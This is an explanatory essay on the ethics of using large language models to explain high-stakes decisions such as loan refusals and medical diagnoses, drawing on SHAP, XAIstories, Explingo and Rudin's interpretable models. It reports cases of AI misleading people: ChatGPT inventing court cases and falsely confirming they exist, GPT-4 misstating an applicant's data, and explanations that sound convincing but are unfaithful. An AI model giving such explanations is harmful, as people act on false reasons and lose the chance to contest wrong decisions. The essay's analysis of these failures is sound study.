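# The ethics of using large language models to explain high-stakes AI decisions to users

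## What it means for a language model to explain a decision

A large language model (LLM) learns from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. People now use LLMs to explain why an AI system made a decision about them, such as why a bank's software refused a loan or why a diagnostic program labelled a tumour malignant. These systems usually return a score or label without a reason. The field of explainable AI (XAI) develops methods to show people why a system gave a particular output. Most of these methods return numbers and charts, which an LLM can turn into a paragraph that a patient or borrower can follow. The ethical problem is that the paragraph can be convincing but wrong about the decision, so a reader may accept a decision that deserved a challenge.

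### One refused loan

In an invented example, a bank scores loan applications with a risk model. Scores run from 0 to 1, a higher score means a riskier loan, and the bank refuses any application above 0.50. One applicant scores 0.55. The bank's software breaks her score down into a base value of 0.20, plus 0.25 for her debt ratio (the share of her income that goes to paying debts) and 0.15 for her missed payments, minus 0.05 for her income.

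A breakdown like this is a feature attribution, a set of numbers for how much each input raised or lowered a model's output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the best-known method, SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations). Its results always take the same additive form:

f(x) = φ₀ + Σφᵢ

Here x is the application and f(x) is the model's score for it, 0.55. The base value φ₀ is the model's average prediction, 0.20, which is the score to expect before knowing anything about the applicant. Each φᵢ is the contribution of one input, and Σ means the sum of all the contributions. They add up to 0.25 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.35, which raises the score from 0.20 to 0.55.

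To calculate the debt ratio's contribution, a computer reveals the applicant's details one at a time and records how far the expected score moves when the debt ratio appears. The size of the move can depend on which details are already known. Suppose there are three inputs, and the debt ratio adds 0.20 when it comes first, 0.25 when it comes second and 0.30 when it comes last. The inputs can arrive in six orders, with the debt ratio in each position twice, so its SHAP value is the average over all six, 0.25. The averaging rule comes from cooperative game theory. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive breakdown meets three conditions: the contributions add up to the score, an absent input gets zero, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes to depend on it more.

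That proof applies only after someone has decided what it means for an input to be "unknown", and there is more than one defensible answer. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. If the bank compared the applicant only with approved borrowers, and their average score were 0.10, the method would divide 0.45 among her inputs instead of 0.35, even though she and the model were the same. Two standard ways of filling in the unknown inputs give the same result only when the inputs are statistically independent, and debt ratio and income are not. Sarpong and Commey also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

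They also warn that attributions are generally not causal effects, which matters to applicants who have been refused. The 0.25 attributed to the debt ratio does not mean that paying off the debts would lower the score by 0.25. To find out how the score would change, the bank has to run the model again on the changed application.

### What the language model has to work with

An LLM can come into this story in three ways, and the difference between them lies mostly in what information reaches it.

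In a narrated explanation, the risk model makes the decision, SHAP computes how much each feature contributed, and an LLM puts those contributions into prose. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, did this for credit scoring, among other tasks. Their prompt described the dataset, explained how SHAP works, gave the predicted class and whether the prediction had been correct, and included a table of each feature's value and SHAP value. A bank deciding on a live application would not yet know whether the prediction was correct. The prompt then asked GPT-4 for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about why the model could have made the prediction. Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024), in *LLMs for XAI*, gave the LLM less information, only each feature's name, value, contribution and average value.

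The narrating LLM is given the 0.25 but has no access to the model that produced the score, so it cannot check whether a smaller debt would have changed the outcome. If it adds that heavy debts leave little room for emergencies, it is drawing on general knowledge that may have nothing to do with how the risk model works. Zytek and colleagues count such background as a benefit because it can "explain the explanation". It can be, but the applicant cannot tell which sentences came from the attribution and which the LLM added.

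Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, show how much wording can add to an explanation. They present one credit case as bare SHAP values, as a list in sentences and as a narrative. In the narrative, the model "starts by looking at" the amount of credit, which pushes towards bad risk, and then the applicant's age of 22 pulls the assessment back. Cedro and Martens want narratives to have this sequence and cause-and-effect structure because people follow stories more easily than lists. But SHAP values are averages over every possible order, so the order in the narrative comes from the writer, and the causal language goes beyond what Sarpong and Commey think an attribution can support. Narratives can also misstate the numbers.

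The bank could instead give the application to an LLM, without a risk model. If the LLM answers "refuse" and the loan officer asks it why, the reply is a self-explanation, an LLM's own account of why it gave its answer. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that the LLM has only the text of the application and its earlier answer to draw on. Producing the explanation is "simply another execution of the language model", with no access to the parameters, internal activations or training data behind the first answer. Asking for the reason and the decision in a single prompt may change the decision, but on Sarkar's account it gives the reason no better grounding. There is also no 0.25 in this arrangement unless someone computes an attribution separately.

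Later evidence suggests that Sarkar went too far in calling accurate self-report theoretically impossible under these conditions. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices using randomly set weights, then asked them in a separate conversation how heavily they had weighed each attribute. The models' reports correlated with the real weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Reports from models without the extra training did not correlate with those weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about what people prefer cannot explain the result. However, the trained models may have been retrieving a fact about themselves learned in training rather than observing a decision as it happened. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes from the wider evidence that models can have privileged access to their own workings for certain tasks under favourable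 conditions, but that this access is neither universal nor reliable. This is thin support for using a model's self-report in a refusal letter, since a correlation of about 0.5 leaves most of the variation in the real weights unexplained.

The remaining arrangement is a dialogue in which the user asks an LLM about the decision. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) connects an LLM to eleven functions. One fetches the prediction, and the other ten answer questions such as why the model did not give a different result or what would happen if an input changed. The LLM chooses the function, a program runs it, and the LLM puts the result into words. When the LLM determines that no function is needed, it answers from what it learned in training, so replies in the same chat can come from either source.

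Nguyen and colleagues checked 71 question-and-answer pairs and found that the wording was faithful to the function's output in 93.6% of cases on one dataset and 91.5% on the other. They note that this does not test whether the output itself was faithful to the predictive model. Our applicant would need an attribution that accurately describes the risk model and prose that accurately describes the attribution.

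Many dialogues have no such connection. If she pastes her refusal letter into an ordinary chatbot, the LLM has only the letter and whatever she types. It can explain what a debt ratio is and help her draft an appeal, but anything it says about why this bank refused her, beyond what the letter states, is a guess based on how banks tend to behave.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and reliance

Suppose the letter tells her that the bank refused the loan mainly because her income is low. Most people would find that believable, but it is false, since her income lowered her risk score. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) distinguishes faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output, from plausibility, the degree to which it convinces its reader. The letter about income is plausible but unfaithful. A letter that put the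 debt ratio first and the missed payments second would be faithful to the attribution, and faithful to the model to the extent that the attribution is.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the way developers train LLMs and the demand for user-friendly products favour plausibility in explanations and may reduce their faithfulness. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that every tested model's self-explanations helped other models predict its behaviour.

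An explanation can be faithful even when the decision is wrong. If the missed payments belong to another customer with the same name, an explanation that lists them is faithful because they did raise the score, but the refusal is still a mistake. Subtracting the 0.15 they added suggests a score of about 0.40, which is under the threshold, though the model would have to be rerun on the corrected record to be sure.

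If the loan officer confirms the refusal anyway, that is over-reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is wrong. Under-reliance is the opposite error, rejecting the output when it is right. This happens if the record is accurate and the loan is too risky by the bank's own standard, but the officer approves it because the explanation sounded clumsy. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. An officer shows this bias by going with the 0.55 despite having bank statements that show every payment was on time. This tendency is one cause of over-reliance. Errors of both kinds are hard to count in lending because an applicant who is refused a loan has no chance to show that she would have repaid it.

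A letter might say that the bank refused a loan "because the application did not meet our lending criteria". This is phrased as a reason but does not tell the applicant why she was refused. Researchers call such text a placebo explanation and use it as an experimental control. If readers trust it as much as a real explanation, their trust in the real one does not come from its content.

### Who reads the explanation

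The loan officer, like a doctor using a diagnostic system, is a professional who makes the decision. Both have the file, the training to check an explanation against it, and usually the authority to depart from the system's advice. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a doctor may spot flawed reasoning in an explanation whose technical vocabulary impresses a lay reader. But this expertise helps only if the professional checks the explanation. Agarwal and colleagues worry about a doctor who accepts an unfaithful explanation unchecked and bases the patient's treatment on it.

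The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. She cannot inspect the model, yet she may be the only one who knows that the missed payments are not hers. Munch and Bjerring (2024), in *Can large language models help solve the cost problem*, give this as one reason for a moral right to explanation: people who understand an automated decision can detect and contest its errors. (What the law grants is a separate matter.)

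People can misunderstand a decision even when the explanation is sound. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit-limit decision, including SHAP values. Participants generally interpreted the content of the explanations correctly, but when they wanted to know something that wasn't there, they often made a plausible assumption without noticing. The sample is small, but the mistake is easy to make. Someone who learns that her debt ratio added 0.25 will naturally want to know how much debt to pay off, which she cannot work out from that figure.

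Lay people who consult a chatbot without a professional get both the answer and the reasons to believe it from the same system. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% of US adults had used chatbots this way in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that some use them to make their own diagnoses or to learn more about lab results, and that nearly all users find the information helpful. That is the users' own judgment, and they can find an explanation helpful even when it is unfaithful.

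The same person can be in two of these positions at once. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) counts nearly two million ChatGPT messages a week about health insurance, and Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) lists appeals against insurance denials among the uses. Someone who uses ChatGPT to appeal a denial is both the subject of the insurer's decision and a lay person alone with a system whose only information about that decision is what the person types in.

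### When the stakes are high

The stakes of a decision depend on how severe the harm would be if it were wrong, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the person affected has a real chance to contest it. A poor film recommendation wastes an evening, but a family refused a loan may lose a house even if the bank can reconsider, because the seller may not wait. Medicine has worse cases. Munch and Bjerring imagine an LLM telling a patient that a disease is mainly genetic when it comes mainly from the patient's way of life. The patient then sees no point in changing anything and misses the chance to act.

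A wrong explanation can make a decision harder to contest. If the letter wrongly gives the applicant's income as the reason, she will spend her appeal collecting payslips, and the other customer's missed payments will stay on her record. With no explanation, she might have asked to see the whole file.

People disagree about whether institutions should use LLMs to explain high-stakes decisions. Some say they should, because institutions owe the people affected an explanation and human explainers cost too much to provide one for everybody. Others say they should not, because a convincing explanation with no reliable connection to the decision can mislead people more than no explanation would. Still others would allow a system only after tests with its intended users show that its explanations help them tell right decisions from wrong ones.

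## The case for using language models to explain decisions

The case for LLM explanations is that institutions have a moral duty to explain high-stakes decisions, and an LLM can write an explanation for less than a cent. If these explanations are good enough, institutions can no longer cite cost as a reason for not explaining their decisions.

### Why institutions owe people explanations

One reason for the duty to explain is autonomy, a person's control over her own life. A patient who doesn't know why a program classified her tumour as malignant will find it harder to choose a treatment. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, points out that knowing the reason for a decision can be useful even when nothing could have changed it. Someone whose health insurer refuses a request because of a pre-existing condition cannot get rid of the condition, but she can look for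 another insurer or vote for a different healthcare system.

Explanations also help people catch errors, such as another customer's missed payments on the applicant's record, but they are less useful for detecting unfairness. The applicant cannot tell from her own letter whether the bank requires a higher salary from her than from other people. Taylor notes that she would need to know how the bank applies its criteria across the population.

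Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to have a say in an institution's rules, plan around them, and get mistakes corrected. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model that scored teachers and was used in decisions about whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to explain why their colleagues had lost their jobs. A teacher in that position cannot work towards the standard or show that the model has misjudged her. Vredenburgh thinks this is a serious complaint against any institution whose power people cannot realistically avoid.

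People may need an explanation of a decision as well as evidence about it. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score, on a personality test in the application. That was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a parent who is a lawyer, and if they knew only the score, they would probably not realise that they had grounds to complain. They would also need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

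On the account Vredenburgh takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a weighty interest supports a right to explanations only if explanations protect that interest better than the alternatives do and the burdens they impose are tolerable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the arrangement. The argument for using LLMs concerns the condition about burdens.

### The cost problem

Vredenburgh argues that an accurate explanation of a complicated model may be too hard for most people to use, while a simple one may leave out what they need. Tailoring the explanation to each person would help, but she thinks it would cost decision-makers too much.

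Munch and Bjerring call the expense of suitable explanations the cost problem, using a hospital as their example. Some costs are fixed, such as computing, specialised staff and updates for the explanation software, but the larger problem is the cost that recurs with every patient. Most patients cannot read a chart of SHAP values, and there is no mechanical procedure for turning the chart into something a particular patient can use. The hospital therefore needs people who understand both the SHAP values and the medicine, or patients will get too much information or misunderstand it. Employing these people may cost so much that it cancels the benefit of automating the diagnosis, in which case the right to explanation starts to fail its own cost condition.

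They propose training an LLM to do the specialist's job. The hospital collects a varied set of past tumour cases, each with the patient's features, the SHAP values and the program's diagnosis. Medical experts then write answers to questions that patients might ask about these cases, with explanations suited to different levels of understanding. The hospital fine-tunes an LLM on these examples, using the case and question as the input and the expert's explanation as the target output. If the examples are varied enough, the LLM should learn to explain cases that no expert has written about.

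In Munch and Bjerring's sample explanation for a patient, the size and density of her benign tumour were "key considerations" and family history played a minor role. The explanation adds that her general health and recent tests "contributed positively to the diagnosis", which could mean that they pointed towards a benign tumour or only that they had some influence on the diagnosis. If she noticed the ambiguity, she could ask which was meant.

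Using a language model to explain decisions can save money. Zytek, Pido and colleagues (*Explingo*, 2024) spent about $8.44 to generate and grade 2,197 narrated explanations with GPT-4o, or 0.38 cents each. If a specialist costs $60 an hour and spends ten minutes with each patient, one explanation costs $10, about 2,600 times as much. Their system also needs far less preparation than Munch and Bjerring's hospital, since it works from about five hand-written examples without fine-tuning. The 0.38 cents does not cover building the diagnostic model or paying anyone to check the result.

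Labour may not be the only obstacle, because institutions still need a reason to pay for explanations even if they become cheaper to produce. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* observes that explanation tools for consumers remain rare despite the research on them, and suggests that a central reason may be that nobody has found a viable way to make money from them. It proposes combining explanations with advertising, which its subtitle calls "a double-edged sword".

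### The ethical costs

Munch and Bjerring concede that using language models to explain decisions brings risks of discrimination, fabrication and privacy violations, and they have better answers to some of these than to others.

The risk of discrimination arises because patients have to put their questions into words, and people of higher socioeconomic status are on average better at this. Munch and Bjerring reply that doctors have class biases too. But a doctor can see from a patient's face that she is confused or anxious and explain again, whereas an LLM that only receives text depends on her saying so. Munch and Bjerring expect systems that can interpret non-verbal cues to eventually reduce this difference between doctors and LLMs.

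Fabrication is the harder problem. Doctors give false explanations too, but Munch and Bjerring accept that the comparison has limits. Well-meaning doctors misread data without inventing it, and their mistakes follow patterns that other people can learn to expect. An LLM's errors can be more random and more extreme. Munch and Bjerring suggest better training examples, rules that constrain the output, and checks against published research in databases such as PubMed. The database checks would catch a false claim about what causes a disease, but not one about why the program called a particular tumour malignant, because no journal article contains that information. Someone or something has to compare the text with the SHAP values to catch that error.

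They also suggest human review. Checking every explanation would bring back the cost that the LLM was meant to remove, so they would prioritise explanations that involve high-stakes decisions, significantly affect care or trigger an automated warning, and audit a random sample of the rest. This somewhat undercuts their argument, because the right to explanation that created the cost problem already concerns high-stakes decisions. In the tumour clinic, nearly every explanation would qualify for priority, so the hospital would be paying its specialists again, although checking a paragraph should take less time than writing one.

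The privacy risk comes partly from training the LLM on patients' records, which it can leak. Malicious users can also craft prompts that draw out information they should not have. Munch and Bjerring think this is worse than the risk from human staff, who have professional duties of confidentiality. They suggest restricted access, monitoring and differential privacy, a technique that makes it hard to infer any one person's data from a model's output. A hospital could also run a small LLM on its own machines. In 2024, Zytek and colleagues briefly tried a small local model that was already a year old. It matched the style of their examples but did not always interpret the attribution correctly. Newer models may do better.

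### What the builders made and measured

Munch and Bjerring cite TalkToModel as evidence that LLMs can help explain decisions to users. Slack and colleagues published this dialogue system in 2023, and it works with any classifier trained on tabular data, such as loan records. An LLM connects users to the explanation method, so they can ask why the classifier made a prediction, how different inputs would change it, or how the classifier works in general. Martens and colleagues note that TalkToModel's replies are fairly simple, such as how important a feature is. Their own system, XAIstories, writes a fuller narrative.

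XAIstories narrates SHAP values for tabular data and counterfactuals for images. A counterfactual is a change to the input that would have led to a different result. The software blurs one part of a picture at a time until the classifier's answer changes, then tells GPT-4 which part made the difference. In one case a classifier had mistaken a lighthouse for a missile, and blurring a cloud changed the result. GPT-4 suggested that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch.

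Martens and colleagues asked 82 people to write their own explanations of such mistakes and compare them with the LLM's. In 75.4% of cases, they found the LLM's story at least as convincing as their own. When GPT-4 wrote without the counterfactual, and so had no information about what had influenced the classifier, the figure was still 66.8%. Most of the persuasive power seems to come from the LLM's ability to produce a sensible explanation, since the information about the classifier added only 8.6 percentage points.

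The SHAP stories did even better with lay readers, who found them convincing 93.2% of the time. Data scientists, who also saw the SHAP values, agreed 77.8% of the time, but only 38.9% felt more confident in their own understanding with the stories. Five data scientists objected that the stories made assumptions beyond the data.

The best evidence in the paper is a comprehension test with 68 people, who answered questions about credit decisions using either a story or a SHAP plot:

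| Task | Story | Plot |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reason | 83.8% correct | 33.8% correct |
| Predict the effect of changing two features | 64.7% correct | 48.5% correct |
| Pick the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% correct | 61.7% correct |
| Decide whether to lend | 44.1% agreed with the model | 44.1% agreed with the model |

The first two differences are statistically significant. People understood the explanation much better as a story, as Munch and Bjerring's argument requires. However, the format made no difference to how often they agreed with the model about lending, and agreement would not have shown that their decisions were good. The improvement was in the accuracy of people's answers, although Martens and colleagues write that the extra time people spent on the stories improved "decision quality".

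The paper's sample loan story also contains errors. The data describe a man who rents his home and has savings below 100 Deutsche Marks, but GPT-4 wrote that he lives in his own house and has a "significant" savings amount. To their credit, Martens and colleagues published the first response instead of picking a better one. The man would notice the error about the house, but someone rating how convincing the story sounds might not.

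Zytek and colleagues built Explingo to catch errors like this automatically. Its narrator is GPT-4o with a prompt that contains the most important SHAP contributions, a description of their format, a line about what the model predicts, and a few examples of the style the user wants. Its grader uses separate GPT-4o prompts to score three qualities. Accuracy (A) is 1 if everything in the text matches the attribution and 0 otherwise. Completeness (C) runs from 0 to 2 and depends on whether the text covers every feature, its value and the direction of its effect. Fluency (F) runs from 0 to 4 and measures how closely the style matches the examples. A formula based on word count gives a fourth score from 0 to 4, conciseness (S). The total grade is

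G = 4A + 2C + F + S

so each quality can contribute up to 4 points, for a maximum of 16. On 50 narratives with human labels, the grader agreed with the humans 96% of the time about accuracy, and it passed one of the 16 narratives that were inaccurate. Completeness also reached 96%.

The average scores show what happened when the narrator had examples to imitate:

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness | Total |
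|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 | 11.32 |
| Five hand-written | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 13.71 |
| One hand-written and three generated | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 | 15.03 |

Without examples, every narrative was accurate but long-winded. Examples made the text more readable but less accurate, and the highest-scoring combination gave up some accuracy for style. This trade can be worse than the total score suggests. A narrative with a false statement can still score 12 out of 16 if it is complete, fluent and short, which is higher than the average for the narratives written without examples. Zytek and colleagues let users change how much each measure counts, and they suggest hiding any narrative that scores below a threshold and showing a chart instead. A bank that did this would be wise to base the threshold on accuracy alone.

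It is hard to tell from these scores how often the narrator makes mistakes. The paper reports an average accuracy of 3.80 for its two best settings, but the scores it lists for those settings across the nine datasets average about 3.2. Some of the low scores were probably the grader's mistakes. One set of narratives about malicious PDF files got zero for accuracy, perhaps because they used phrases like "the larger file size" and the grader had no information about how large files usually are. Zytek and colleagues acknowledge that it may be difficult to produce narratives that people can trust in high-risk domains without a highly accurate grader.

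Apart from the comprehension test, the XAIstories and Explingo studies measured only the quality of the text or readers' opinions of it. The small pilot in *LLMs for XAI* also measured opinions. Of its 20 participants, 12 preferred narratives and four preferred plots. Participants also rated narratives higher for helping them know when to trust the algorithm (3.86 against 3.09 out of 5), but Zytek and colleagues did not test whether they could actually tell when to trust it.

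### Whether the duty extends to these explanations

Some philosophers reject the duty to explain decisions. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that the most plausible versions of the right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to secure what people want from them. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a right. Rarity doesn't seem decisive, since most people never need to appeal a decision either, and nobody knows in advance which refusals are mistaken. The easier explanations are to produce, the less often they need to matter to be worth providing. Taylor's doubt is harder to answer this way. She argues that the reasons for wanting explanations often call for something that automated systems may be unable to supply, including the reasons behind a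 decision, and she would evaluate the systems by their outcomes instead.

Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) question whether self-advocacy can support a general right to explanation. To serve self-advocacy, an explanation has to be reliable, so that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, so that someone can check it independently. They argue that demanding full explanations that meet these requirements would make decisions less accurate wherever the decision-maker has to discover the relevant criteria and cannot set them in advance. They think people are still owed such explanations in some cases, on grounds of legality, fairness or trust.

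Their two requirements are a useful test even for someone who accepts the right. A self-explanation comes with nothing to check it against, but a narrated explanation can partly meet the second requirement if the bank prints the SHAP values next to the prose. The applicant or her adviser can then check whether the prose matches the values, though not whether the values describe the model correctly.

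These systems also produce something different from what Vredenburgh says institutions owe people. She asks for the general rules, the reasons for having them, and information about what people can do to meet them, not the history of each decision. The Australian government wrongly accused welfare recipients of owing it money because its software assumed people earned their yearly income evenly across the year, when many recipients had seasonal or irregular work. Once the general method was public, recipients could contest their debts without knowing how the software had handled their own case. Each of them would have learned from a story about SHAP values that reported income raised the estimate, but not that the software wrongly assumed even earnings.

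Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, and a justification, which gives reasons meant to make it acceptable. The 0.25 for the debt ratio is part of an explanation, but it does not justify judging the applicant by her debt ratio at all. An LLM could easily write a paragraph defending the practice, but unless the bank supplied the reasons, the LLM would be inventing them.

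This suggests a better use for the LLM. Vredenburgh says that people need experts, free of charge, to help them use explanations, as caseworkers do in welfare offices. After Indiana automated its welfare system, applicants received notices that cited "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to ask which paper or signature was missing. An LLM with access to the rules and the applicant's file could answer that question. Vredenburgh allows for AI experts where an institution distributes benefits and no single decision matters too much, with human help for people who appeal. She sees a stronger case for human experts where decisions can cause harm.

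Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, would change the decision process instead. He argues that current explanations of AI systems typically fall short of the goals people set for them, and that what matters is whether someone can explain the final decision. If a loan officer uses the model only as support and decides on grounds she can state herself, she can explain a refusal without explaining the model. This satisfies the duty to explain the decision, but it gives up much of the saving that made automation attractive.

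Defenders of LLM explanations can still rightly say that an incomplete explanation is better than none. A letter that leaves out the small effect of an applicant's income, for example, still directs her to her debts and missed payments. But the argument doesn't cover false explanations, which Vredenburgh calls useless or harmful because people act on them and get no closer to their goals. If 95% of letters were accurate, 50 of every 1,000 refused applicants would get a false one, and many of them would have no way to tell.

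A bank could also explain a decision without an LLM by filling in a fixed sentence from the SHAP table: "The factors that raised your risk score most were your debt ratio and your missed payments." This costs even less than an LLM and cannot add invented details. Martens and colleagues compared their stories with plots, not with a sentence like this, so the 50-point gain on their first question may come more from using words than from using an LLM. But a fixed sentence cannot answer an applicant who writes back to ask how much debt she would have to pay off. The case for an LLM is much stronger there, if it can rerun the risk model with a lower debt figure.

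## The case against offering their explanations in high-stakes decisions

Opponents of LLM explanations make two separate arguments. The first is that the text often does not describe how the decision was made, even though it appears to. The second is that even accurate explanations are the wrong safeguard, and that institutions should instead protect people by checking the results of their decisions or by giving good reasons for them. A bank that used better software to make its explanations accurate would still have to answer the second argument.

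### Explanations from outside the decision

Sarkar calls an explanation "mechanismal" if it represents facts about how a model produced its output, such as the model's structure, training data or weights. SHAP is one of his examples. He calls an LLM's explanation of its own answer an "exoplanation" because it is exogenous to the answer, or from outside it. An exoplanation can be correct and can appeal to causes and evidence, but Sarkar thinks it gives no deeper view of the answer than the answer itself does.

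A narrated explanation can contain both mechanismal explanation and exoplanation. The 0.25 for the refused applicant's debt ratio comes from the mechanism, while any background the narrator adds about debt is closer to an exoplanation.

Sarkar illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief in 2023 that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. One of them asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was and could be found in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. He could have searched Westlaw himself. The refused applicant is worse off, because the only record of how the model scored her is on the bank's computers.

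Sarkar considers it a dark pattern, a design that tricks users, when a company gives exoplanations to people who expect explanations. He proposes that a chatbot asked to explain itself reply that "as a language model, I am incapable of explaining my own behaviour". Given the newer evidence on self-report, "incapable" is probably too strong. He says the chatbot could also offer clearly labelled arguments for and against its answer. He also recommends co-audit tools, which help people check AI output by a separate route. For example, an ordinary program can describe what an AI-written spreadsheet formula does, and a chatbot can link to its sources.

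Sarkar's evidence for the disclaimer is indirect, because none of the studies he cites tested one. They found that people reasoned better when a system framed its explanations as questions, and understood a text better when they had questions to guide them. The idea also suits some readers better than others. A loan officer could use arguments for and against refusing a loan to think the case through. But the applicant wants to know why the bank refused her, and a disclaimer only tells her that the explanation doesn't answer that question.

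Explanations that come from a computation can fail too. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) list seven faults. Two of these researchers also worked on XAIstories, so the criticism does not come only from opponents of such explanations. An explanation can be unfaithful, as when a bank cites "employment stability" although its model doesn't use it. It can also be unstable, because software that approximates SHAP values relies on random sampling, and two runs on the same case can pick out different features as important.

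An explanation can also be cherry-picked. In one of their examples, the bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller request. This is true, but the bank leaves out that she would also have got it if she were a man. A bank using an LLM could do this without intending to deceive anyone. If it tells the LLM to mention only things the customer can change, which sounds considerate, the explanation will never mention the applicant's sex.

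Martens and colleagues think explanations can be vital, but they warn that a poor one could do more harm than a prediction with no explanation. Most of their cases are invented, so they illustrate how explanations can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Careless speech and what it does to the reader

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, use the term careless speech for text that answers a factual question with apparent authority but without enough care for the truth. Such text has at least one of several defects, including factual errors, missing context, one-sided sources, no sign of uncertainty, and missing or wrong references. They worry less about obvious fabrications than about subtle errors that only an expert would notice. By this definition, a refusal letter can be careless even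 if every sentence in it is true, because it can leave out something the applicant needs to understand the rest.

Wachter and colleagues distinguish careless speech from what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, in which a speaker tries to be convincing without caring what is true. They think bullshit describes the output of an LLM without constraints, but not that of commercial LLMs, which companies train to be helpful, harmless and, to some extent, truthful. Since they don't think an LLM has intentions, they attribute the carelessness to the companies' design choices, and they propose a legal duty on providers to reduce it. Some of their complaints, such as missing references, apply less to today's chatbots than to those of 2024, but an applicant still can't learn from a link to a website why a bank's model refused her.

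In their account, the immediate harm is being misinformed, which means forming a false belief. They set aside later harms to the reader because they think existing law already deals with those harms. But in high-stakes decisions, the later harms are most of the problem.

A false explanation can undermine a patient's consent. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a neural network that was picking up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identified the equipment, not the medical content. Suppose a network like this flags a patient's scan because of that label, but an LLM tells her that the cause was a shadow on her lung, and she agrees to a biopsy. Even if the biopsy doesn't injure her, she agreed to it because of a false explanation. If she had known about the label, she could have asked for another X-ray first.

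An explanation can also lead someone to appeal on the wrong grounds. Suppose a bank rejects a woman who would have got the loan as a man, and its explanation mentions only her low income. She may spend years raising her income when she had grounds for a discrimination complaint. Checking that each sentence of the explanation was true would not have protected her, because the bank told her nothing false.

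### Models that people can read

Rudin wants high-stakes decisions to rely on models that people can read directly instead of black boxes that need a separate explanation. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret.

Her best-known claim is that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be a copy of it, and nobody would need the original. A separate explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere, and the user doesn't know where. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and she concludes that nobody can trust either the explanation or the model.

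An explanation of a single decision can be true even if it describes very little of the model. For example, it can be true that an applicant's missed payments raised her risk score. Rudin has shown that a simple substitute for a complicated model cannot match it in every case, but the applicant doesn't need a substitute, so this result doesn't show that any explanation she receives must be false.

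Rudin is more persuasive when she argues that even close agreement between an explanation and a model's predictions isn't enough, because two models can make nearly the same predictions from different inputs. COMPAS is a secret commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to approximate it. That model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses them can produce a similar pattern.

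Her alternative for such cases comes from an algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the list of if-then rules with the lowest value of

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

The number λ is the price of adding a rule. If it is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when that reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. For data from Broward County, Florida, it found a model with three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

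- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

A short model is also easier to check. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), but a defendant can check his age and record in a minute. The rules may still be unfair, but he can read them without an expert's help, see that the first one treats young men differently from young women, and object to it.

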